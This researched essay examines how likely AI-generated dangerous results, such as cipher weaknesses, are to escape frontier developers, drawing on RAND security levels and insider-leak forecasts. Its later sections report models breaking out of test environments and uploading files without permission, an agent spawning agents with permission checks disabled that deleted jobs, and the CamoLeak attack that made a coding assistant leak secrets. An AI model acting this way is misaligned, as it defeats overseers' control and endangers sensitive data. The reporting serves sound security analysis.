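# How likely AI-generated research results are to escape from a frontier developer, and how that should weigh in judging a task

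## What it means for an AI-generated result to escape

In early December 2026, OpenAI announced that its researchers and Anthropic's, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and are keeping the methods secret.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now use those models for their own research, and some of the results are dangerous because they are correct. An honest model that does exactly what its user asked can still return a working method for breaking a cipher, which a thief could use as well as an auditor. Much writing on AI safety concerns a different problem, models that deceive their users or pursue their own aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives the danger of correct results a general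 name, "information hazard", which it defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

Whether a result will stay inside the company matters a good deal when choosing what to ask an AI to do, and in what order. Suppose a developer could ask its models to search a common encryption scheme for weaknesses, or to help the scheme's users move to a replacement, which would take three years. If a weakness would certainly stay secret, searching first does little harm and shows how urgent the move is. If it would probably get out within six months, searching first could leave users exposed for two and a half years. Bostrom applied similar reasoning to weapons research, suggesting that the United States might do well not to pursue electromagnetic pulse weapons because it relies so heavily on electronics that its adversaries would gain more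 from their existence. He also suggested that secrets may leak faster the further ahead their owner is, which would be a problem for a developer whose models are well ahead of everyone else's.

### Terms

A *result* is a finding, method, design or piece of code that comes mainly from an AI system inside a developer. It *escapes* when its usable content reaches anyone outside the group meant to hold it, whether by theft, accident, publication or release. Deliberate publication counts because an attacker can do the same harm with a published method as with a stolen one. A confidential report to a government does not count if the developer meant to add those officials to the group.

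The *escape probability* is the chance that a result escapes within a stated period. The period matters because a 10 per cent chance within a month calls for a quite different decision from a 10 per cent chance within ten years. The *escape rate* is the chance of escape per unit of time through one particular route, given that the result has not escaped yet. *Independent discovery* is when someone else reaches the same result without any leak. The harm may be the same as after an escape, but better security would not have prevented it. All of these affect the *hazard of a task*, which is the expected harm that counts against asking an AI to do it, leaving aside the benefits.

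The *defence window* is the time between producing a result and having protection in place against its misuse. One result can have a different window for each group that needs protection. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of schemes that does not share the weaknesses they found. An executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to the Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urges large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. These timetables were originally a response to quantum computers, but the same move also protects against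 the weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic found. The window never closes for encrypted traffic that has already been recorded, because a later upgrade cannot protect it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already recording such traffic in the hope of reading it later.

### Existence, method and tool

Three things can get out. Outsiders may learn that a result exists, or what it concerns, without learning how it works. This is *existence disclosure*, and it falls short of escape. They may learn the method, which a competent specialist could then apply. Or they may get a working tool, such as attack code or a pathogen's full genetic sequence, which spares its user much of the specialist's work. These roughly match three of Bostrom's categories. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a potent possibility, an idea hazard from a general idea without the details,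 and a data hazard from the details themselves.

Revealing only that a result exists can still save an outsider a lot of work. On 2 December 2026 the NSA said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption now in use, but gave no details. The same day, the investor Nic Carter offered two explanations, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). One was a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the number problems behind older encryption, and the other was official worry about a newer family of schemes based on lattices. Three days later OpenAI said in a statement that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research.

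A better-documented case comes from Google's quantum computing group, which tried in March 2026 to reveal only that a result existed. The group had found quantum circuits, the programs of a quantum computer, that could attack the elliptic curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies using far fewer resources than earlier circuits. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that one version would need at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations. They backed these figures with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets readers check a claim without seeing the information behind it. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the aim was to let others verify the vulnerability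 without showing attackers how to exploit it.

The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that needed similar resources and were slightly better on one measure. Craig Gidney, who had found the Google improvement, explained how in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). The step in the attack that uses the most resources is a multiplication. The Google group had already described a more compact way to multiply in a paper on an unrelated algorithm, and Schrottenloher applied it to the attack. Gidney doubts that the secret would have lasted long even without that clue. Announcing a hidden solution draws many more people to the problem and assures them that one exists. It also lets anyone willing to use force know whom to coerce.

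This is only one case, and the outsider had unusual help, with an exact target and the key technique already in print. A vaguer announcement should reveal less. Still, the case is a reason to think that announcing that a result exists speeds up independent discovery, even when the method never leaks.

### What makes a result easy or hard to keep

How hard a result is to keep secret depends partly on what kind of result it is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, lists four properties that affect how hard an insight is to secure (size, access, medium and observability) and two that affect how much an attacker would want it (transferability and shelf life). "Insights" here means techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, such as a better way to train a model. The paper does not discuss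 results in biology, mathematics or computer security, so applying its list to them takes some judgement.

*Size* carries over easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a range from a new prompt format or tuning trick, which a person can convey in a few sentences of conversation, to a complete, custom-built training pipeline, which takes tens of thousands of lines of code. Anyone who has understood the tuning trick can leave with it in memory, while a thief who wants the pipeline has to copy files. A result's importance doesn't indicate its size. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models rest, is compact enough that participants in RAND's expert workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call. In mathematics, too, the step that unlocks a problem may take a paragraph while the full proof takes a hundred pages.

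*Access* means the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Dangerous results outside AI research may be easier to keep secret in this respect. A developer can't benefit from a better training method until many engineers work with it, but a weakness in a cipher improves no product, so only a handful of people need to know about it. Secrecy becomes harder once work on a defence begins, because the people repairing the affected systems usually have to learn something about the weakness.

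The *medium* is where the insight is stored, whether in documents, source code, slides, model weights or somebody's memory. Unlike a human result, an AI-generated one first exists as text in the records of a model's work. Employees may not have read it yet, and until someone does, nobody can take it away in memory. The records have other weaknesses, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access, such as coding assistants, might show restricted material to staff who have no clearance for it.

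*Observability*, whether outsiders can infer the insight from how a system behaves, carries over least well. Customers can notice that a new model reasons at length before it answers, and competitors can work backwards from that. A cryptographic weakness leaves no such trace in a product, but outsiders can watch the developer's conduct for signs such as a sudden hurry to replace its own encryption.

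*Transferability* originally meant how easily a technique moves between model families, hardware and tasks. For an attack, the nearest equivalent is the number of targets it works against. A bug in one program may expose only that program's users, whereas a flaw in the mathematics of a common cipher exposes everyone who relies on it.

*Shelf life* needs more adjustment. An AI technique loses its value when something better replaces it or when a rival finds it too, sometimes within weeks. Rediscovery matters just as much for other kinds of results, but obsolescence may matter less, since a theorem, for example, does not go out of date. A software flaw becomes less valuable to an attacker as users install the fix, so its shelf life depends on the defence window. A biological method with no countermeasure could stay dangerous indefinitely.

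The recipient also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is little use to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to use it, though the thief can sell it to someone who has them. A software exploit may require only a laptop. A biological design requires a laboratory and people with practical experience, and Google's circuits require a quantum computer larger than any that exists. Results with the same probability of escape can therefore differ greatly in the harm they would cause.

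### Why results are harder to guard than model weights

Most public discussion of security at AI companies has been about *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which RAND calls the crown jewels of a developer's work. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimated that stealing a frontier model's weights means moving about 2 terabytes of data out of the company, while stealing a valuable share of a month's research secrets means moving about 1 kilobyte. Dean put the ratio at around a million, but these figures imply about two billion.

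A kilobyte is roughly half a page of text. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, 2 terabytes of weights take nearly two days to send, while a kilobyte takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A developer can hope to protect weights by limiting how much data flows out of its data centres, but no such limit will stop half a page of text. Even a large result, such as 50,000 lines of code, comes to perhaps 2 megabytes, which is a millionth the size of the weights and would fit in an email attachment.

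Weights can also stay in one place, on guarded servers, while insights spread over laptops, messages and people. Dean, a forecaster, guessed in April 2025 that around 1,000 employees at a leading American developer had fairly broad access to its research secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. His guess concerns AI techniques, which many staff need. If only ten people know a cryptographic result, a hundredth as many people could leak it, but it is just as small and so just as easy to copy.

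Someone who steals weights gets one working model, whereas a stolen insight about training may improve every model the thief builds afterwards. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model.

### Attackers and security levels

The likelihood of theft also depends on who attempts it. RAND sorts attackers into five levels of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, and matches them with five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5. It introduced both scales in a 2024 report on model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same scales for insights.

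| Attacker | Roughly equivalent to | Budget for the operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some security training, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 likely stops them |
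| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 might plausibly stop most |

A disgruntled researcher with no budget belongs in OC3, because RAND judges that stopping an insider takes about as much investment as stopping a crime syndicate. OC4 operations are routine for the leading cyber powers, which can run more than 100 a year. The claim for SL5 is weaker than the others, since RAND says only that one could plausibly make it.

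A security level doesn't give the probability that a result will escape. RAND doesn't put a number on "likely". Dean supplied one, a 95 per cent chance of holding off a given attempt, but the chance of escape also depends on the number of attempts. If ten independent attempts each have a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. A company may also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a developer might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, so a firm's reputation for guarding its models is weak evidence of how well it guards what those models discover.

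### The routes out

A result can escape by four main routes. First, staff can take it with them when they leave. The policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets along. Second, spies and intruders can get it by recruiting an employee, stealing a password or listening in on a meeting. Third, the developer can disclose it by publishing it or selling a product that reveals it. Fourth, the developer can train a later model on records containing the result, and a competitor may then extract some of what that model knows by *distillation*, which means training its own model on the first one's answers.

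## The view that results will escape within months

Some people who have worked at frontier developers think these routes are so open that whatever a developer knows will reach its rivals and at least one foreign intelligence service within months. If they are right, anyone choosing a task for an AI should treat a dangerous result as almost public from the day the model produces it.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

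Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in spring 2024. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published that June, he predicted that within 12 to 24 months American labs would make the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever a human mind can, and would "promptly" leak them to the Chinese Communist Party. That period covers both the discovery and the leak. He gave no figure for the delay between them, though "promptly" suggests weeks or months.

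Aschenbrenner said the leading labs had very little protection against theft. Thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks and few barriers between teams. The labs kept material on online services that he considered easy to hack. Staff talked at parties in San Francisco, and passers-by could look through the office windows. A rival could also hire someone who knew the secrets, perhaps for $100 million. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs.

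He thought the secrets were valuable enough to attract a serious effort to steal them, since they could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that he was sure people were trying to steal them, according to Mezha Media's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*.

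Aschenbrenner also explained why companies would not fix the problem on their own. A lab that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown to improve security falls behind competitors that don't, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted it.

He did not think leaks were inevitable, however. He wrote that probably only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, and that a company could vet and monitor dozens of people closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it all away in an hour's conversation. He based his prediction on how the labs were behaving in 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company disagreed with many of his claims, including his description of its security, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could,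 too* (2024).

The 24 months ended in June 2026 without a clear answer. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an evaluation for which Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis, found security still about as inadequate as Aschenbrenner had described. It is harder to tell whether the breakthroughs leaked. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) put two leading Chinese models only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, which is roughly what fast leaks would produce. But the scorecard also credits Chinese developers with real inventions and finds the allegations of distillation credible. Either the inventions or distillation could explain the small gap without stolen secrets.

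One reader of Harris's evaluation objected that China had not mounted a cyberattack to steal model weights or secrets. Another replied that the evidence might not have surfaced yet, which seems right. Dean's forecast used a poll in which about ten people gave the US government only a 47 per cent chance of noticing within a month if a state stole a frontier model's weights in 2027. A research result that fits in half a page of text is much easier to steal unnoticed.

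### Access inside OpenAI

In early November 2026, Reuters reported, in a story that NDTV also ran, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", according to five people familiar with the company's practices. Anyone with access to it could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. The monorepo's size and complexity may have deterred some attackers in the past, but an AI agent can now sift through it.

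Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or closed environments, where researchers test new models. Staff often modified the tools, and OpenAI did not always check whether the changes had made them easier to break into. Weak sandboxes are a particular problem for AI-generated results because a model may produce a dangerous result during testing, as happened with the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found.

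Some staff who raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The New York Times had reported a similar exchange in September. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carried that story, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments, and in some incidents its systems moved files onto the open internet without permission, so a result could escape without anyone stealing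 it.

Most of these sources are anonymous, and much of what they describe is in the past. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls and now reviews its internal tools regularly. But when Reuters asked about an intruder who took details of the GPT-4 model in 2023, OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels available to the whole company. If that is true, it supports the critics, because details worth stealing were in channels every employee could read.

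It is less clear how far this applies to other developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, told the Times that other AI companies were not much better, but he co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is hardly neutral.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean quantified the same worry in April 2025. His forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 while the United States and China race each other.

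He starts with what a thief would want, which is the most useful 10 kilobytes (about five pages of text) of what a company's researchers have learned in the last month. He counts the company's secrets as secure against a class of attacker if there is a 95 per cent chance that an attempt will obtain no more than a tenth of those pages.

Employees have *privileged access* if the company authorises them to see more than a tenth of the top 20 kilobytes from the past 30 days. They are *compromised* if they also actively leak sensitive information to the other side (China, for an American company), whether as spies or under coercion. Dean gives the following figures for the scenario's fictional American leader.

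| Date | Staff with privileged access | Compromised staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.7% |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Dean says the starting share of 0.5 per cent is roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. That would be about five spies, though he doesn't name them or show how he counted. The rise to 1 per cent reflects his own judgement that foreign interest will grow. The number of staff with access falls in 2027 because AI does more of the research and the company, by then alarmed about espionage, shuts most people out.

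Dean gives counts of compromised people, but his shares can also be used to calculate the chance that at least one person is compromised. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that nobody is compromised is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 200 people at 0.5 per cent each, that is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

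| People who can reach the result | Chance of at least one compromised person, at 0.5% each | At 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 30 | 14% | 26% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The pessimists' case depends little on the exact rate when a thousand people share a secret. Even if each person had only a 0.25 per cent chance of being a leaker, half of Dean's lowest non-zero share, the chance that at least one of them was leaking would be 92 per cent. Someone who is already leaking is likely to pass on a valuable secret soon after learning it, so a compromised insider implies escape within months.

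The end of the forecast looks optimistic by the same formula. Dean expects no compromised staff among the last 100, but if each had a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised, there would still be a 39 per cent chance of at least one.

### What the calculation depends on

The most doubtful assumption is that each employee is compromised independently of the others. Suppose there is an even chance that a foreign agency has found a way through the company's vetting, and that 1 per cent of staff are compromised if it has and none if it hasn't. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one compromised person falls from 63 to 43 per cent among 200 staff, and from 99 to 50 per cent among 1,000. An agency that works hard to place one person in every important group, and then stops, would raise the chance instead. The true figure could therefore be well above or below the one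 from the simple calculation.

Dean's definition of "compromised" requires active leaking now, while a historical count of spies may include people who passed on secrets only once or twice in several years. That would make 0.5 per cent too high for a period of a few months. But the definition leaves out employees who talk to a competitor or a journalist, or who take what they know to a new job, and a result can escape through any of them. A wartime project could also screen its staff more strictly than a company can. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser notes that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude people because of their nationality.

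Whether a single result escapes depends mostly on whether the compromised person can get at it. Someone with privileged access in Dean's sense may see only a tenth of the month's best material, and that tenth may not include the result. The formula should therefore use the number of people who can reach that result. If a developer really does restrict a cryptographic weakness to ten people, the chance that one of them is compromised is 5 to 10 per cent on Dean's shares, and the claim that results escape within months looks weak.

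The former employees' account is the best reply to this. A result that ten people need for their work may sit in a folder that a thousand can open. The thousand also no longer need to know where to look. According to a court filing described by NDTV, an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device used an AI tool meant for staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. To limit a result to the people who need it, a company has to restrict access to its search tools and the records of its models' work as well as the final write-up.

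### The forecast for 2026 against events

Dean expected that at the end of 2026, leading American companies would be protecting their secrets at security level 2, which is too low to stop a crime syndicate or an insider. The year's known break-ins are consistent with that level of security or a lower one. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there they reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. They don't appear to have reached the separate stores where OpenAI says it holds its most sensitive work.

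He was less accurate about effort. He thought the companies were unlikely to significantly change office and staff security before 2027, but OpenAI had already begun by July 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that month that the company was restricting access to code, data and even conversations on key projects, and had disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks. In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Frontier developers have also begun to advertise for counter-intelligence staff. *Help wanted*, in The Straits Times, reports that the hiring tracker Revelio Labs calls this a new phenomenon.

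Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast's central numbers, which are 2,000 people with access and 20 of them compromised. The one OpenAI insider known to face charges this year has pleaded not guilty. He allegedly had ties to Saudi Arabia, so he would not count in Dean's tally. *AI 2027* also depicts Chinese intelligence constantly stealing secrets at a low level by mid-2026, which no public evidence confirms or rules out.

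AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the lead between the top American companies at zero to two months, while its AI 2027 scenario had predicted three to nine. A company with such a small lead has more reason to put off security work that would slow it down.

### From a stream of techniques to one guarded result

Dean's polls are easy to criticise. One had 27 respondents at a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, and the other had about ten on a video call two months later. All the respondents were anonymous, and people who attend such events probably worry about theft more than most. The smaller group estimated a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers on a US government project would include a spy or a coerced person, even after selection to prevent it. Dean cites this as support for his estimate, but the respondents may simply have had the same historical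 cases in mind as Dean.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on them, though. Working backwards from 51 per cent gives a chance of about 0.36 per cent that any given person is compromised, somewhat below Dean's figure. With a thousand people, it is still almost certain that at least one is compromised.

A harder objection is that Dean forecasts the theft of a stream of training techniques. A developer fails his standard if any tenth of a month's best material gets out, and a thief can take that much every month without getting the finding the developer most wants to hide. Far fewer people need to know about a weakness in a cipher than about a training technique, so a company could do badly on Dean's measure and still keep the weakness secret for years.

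Spies, however, choose their targets. An intelligence agency may want a working attack on common encryption more than any training method, and since December 2026 every agency has known that OpenAI and Anthropic have something like one. Aschenbrenner's dozens of people are easier to vet than thousands, but they also give spies fewer people to target, so each may face more pressure than the average employee on whom Dean's 0.5 per cent is based.

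Leaked material may also be useless. Dean measures secrets in kilobytes, but half a page about an attack might leave out the step that makes it work. A hidden microphone might pick up that a weakness exists, and perhaps the general idea, without the details needed for the leak to count as an escape.

A partial leak reveals less of a long program than of a short mathematical idea. Capable AI models narrow this difference, because a recipient can ask one to fill in the missing parts.

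The number of people who know a result also tends to grow. Suppose ten people know of a weakness, and the developer then briefs 190 engineers to repair the affected systems. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that the group includes at least one compromised person rises from 5 to 63 per cent. The developer can avoid much of this increase by telling the engineers only which systems to replace, as long as they can do the work without learning the method.

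## The view that results can be contained for long enough

A developer that knows how to break a cipher has to keep the method secret only until the people who rely on the cipher have replaced it. The case for containment therefore depends only on a few people keeping one chosen result secret, on separate systems, for a limited time. Someone can believe everything the former OpenAI employees say about training techniques and still expect this result to stay secret long enough.

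### Why one result may be easier to guard

Staff don't need a broken cipher for their daily work the way they need a training technique. A few people have to check that the attack works, and someone has to warn the cipher's users. After that the developer could even destroy the write-up.

A small group is also easier to watch, as Aschenbrenner noted. A security team can investigate every time one of ten people opens a particular file, but not every time one of 2,000 employees opens a research document. Spies who collect whatever passes through a company's Slack channels will pick up training tricks with little effort. To get a result that was never on Slack, they have to find out who holds it and mount a separate operation before the defence window closes.

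Small groups have kept technical secrets for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. On average, 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer finding one and an outsider disclosing it. That average predates AI models that can search for such flaws, and it doesn't account for outsiders who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Still, 6.9 years is much longer than "within months".

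### RAND's study of how insights leak

RAND's 2026 study on securing algorithmic insights is the most detailed guide to what containment would take. It concludes that the problem is hard but "not intractable".

The study centred on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten in person and ten in their own time. Most worked in security, including three specialists in human intelligence, and RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on which attacks each of RAND's five classes of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later asked for comments on a draft.

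The researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They then calculated "gap scores", which compare how capable the experts thought an attacker was with how strong they thought the defences were, and used these to adjust the security levels. A high score on this scale means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that most attempts would succeed.

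Readers can't check the scores. The study cites Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix is about dividing up information and contains no scores. RAND's 2024 report on model weights did include a table of its capability assessments.

The study lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight. Thirty-eight come from the report on weights, and the researchers added six, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or showing it to someone.

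| Category | Routes | New for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | |
| Misusing existing passwords and keys | 3 | |
| Undermining the access control system | 2 | |
| Bypassing access control altogether | 2 | |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Former employees; elicitation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Surveillance from outside the building; surveillance from inside |
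| Physical access | 9 | Shoulder surfing |
| Supply chain | 4 | |

Elicitation means drawing information out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation, perhaps at a conference dinner. Shoulder surfing means reading a screen over someone's shoulder. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers obtained sensitive information by sight alone in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

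The experts worried most about human sources. They were concerned about bribery and planted recruits, but also about employees who say too much to friends or in a conference talk. They thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee, an exposed password or a badly configured system.

This finding supports both sides. Technical controls can't stop a person from talking, so the route the experts feared most is one of the hardest to close. But most routes open to amateurs depend on a mistake by the defender, and ten carefully briefed people will make fewer mistakes than a thousand who don't know which of their documents matter.

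### What each security level adds

The study sets out a benchmark for each of five insight security levels. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it and those RAND recommends for protecting weights at the same level.

| Level | Main additions for insights | How the company separates information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection, security software on staff computers, private test models | It doesn't, so any employee who logs in can open anything |
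| 2 | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures for leavers, limits on using insights as training data | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Background checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, a ban on personal devices and USB drives | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and logged transfers |
| 4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive material, production systems cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, travel rules, searches on the way out | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
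| 5 | Government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would probably need to keep a given insight from a given class of attacker. They take no position on which insights a company should protect, and they don't estimate the probability that any level will hold or the harm a theft would cause. They also warn that their list of routes isn't complete and that companies shouldn't treat the benchmarks as a compliance checklist.

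### Compartments

*Compartmentalisation* means dividing secret information into parts and giving each person only the part they need. RAND treats it as the central principle of insight security. A company can't confine an idea to a few servers as it can model weights, but it can limit how many people and computers hold the idea, and how much else an intruder gets by compromising one of them.

RAND illustrates this with a fictional company where a researcher, Dr Chen, wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, her manager asks the other team, whose leader sends only a summary of what she needs. At level 3, the two teams work under codewords, and the monitoring system raises an alert because they have not shared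 information before.

At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. By level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers in a sealed facility write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to a handover point on removable media.

Each step makes it harder to collect a company's secrets in bulk, since an attacker needs a separate operation for every compartment. It does less to protect a single dangerous result, because one compartment holds all of it, and RAND acknowledges that even at level 5 a recruited insider can still reach the contents of their own compartment. Most of the protection for a single result therefore comes from the small number of people inside its compartment.

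A developer could try to divide the result itself, for example by having separate teams hold different parts of an attack program. That might work for 50,000 lines of code, but it won't do much to contain a mathematical trick that takes a paragraph to explain.

### What levels 4 and 5 cost

RAND expects little disruption at levels 1 and 2 and noticeable constraints at level 3, while levels 4 and 5 would "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate". It doesn't estimate how much research speed a company would lose. At level 4, developers working with sensitive insights couldn't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers, and could work remotely only from a few approved offices. At level 5, they couldn't work remotely at all, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The limit on compartments is a serious problem in AI research because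 people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Some of the workshop's experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered such measures essential against a hostile state. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the expense.

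Level 5 security would slow every project if a company applied it everywhere, but a company can protect a single result by applying it only to the people working on that result. If ten people study one cipher, the security slows those ten without delaying the company's next model. This is the best answer to Aschenbrenner's argument that competition prevents companies from protecting their secrets.

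The answer is weaker if the developer wants to keep using AI on the result. A frontier model needs a lot of hardware, which the developer would have to put inside the isolated facility along with a copy of the model's weights. It would be much cheaper to stop work on the attack once someone has confirmed it.

### When AI does the research

AI could reduce the number of people who know a result. A model can do most of the work of breaking a cipher before anybody reads the answer, so fewer people may know how to break it than if a human team had done the work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products. Dean expected AI to help shrink the group that knows a company's secrets to 100 people.

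The group could be much smaller for a single result. If only the employee who set the task and one colleague who checked the answer ever see the method, the chance that either is already compromised is about 1 per cent at Dean's lowest non-zero share of 0.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a group of ten.

But the company then has to keep track of what its AI agents do with the text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that in 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack, CamoLeak, that tricked GitHub's coding assistant into sending out secrets from private code. Fortune (2026) describes a related problem for intelligence agencies, which share secrets only with people who need them. An AI assistant has to see enough secrets to do its job, but it may reveal what it has seen to anyone who finds the right prompt.

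An incident at Anthropic suggests how easily a company can lose track of what its AI agents are doing. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these new agents deleted many other jobs.

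Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the damage. If one had quietly copied a file, Anthropic might never have known. The company says it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

If there are no logs, a thief can't steal the result from them, but the company also can't tell whether the result got out. It needs to know that when deciding how urgently to warn people.

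### OpenAI's and Anthropic's security in 2026

In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3 on RAND's scale. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters couldn't verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

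A company slightly below level 3 can't count on stopping crime syndicates or insiders, let alone a leading state agency.

Anthropic had already admitted much of this. Its second risk report of the year, covering the period to 15 July, came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to rud.is's summary of the appendix on weights, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that higher standard.

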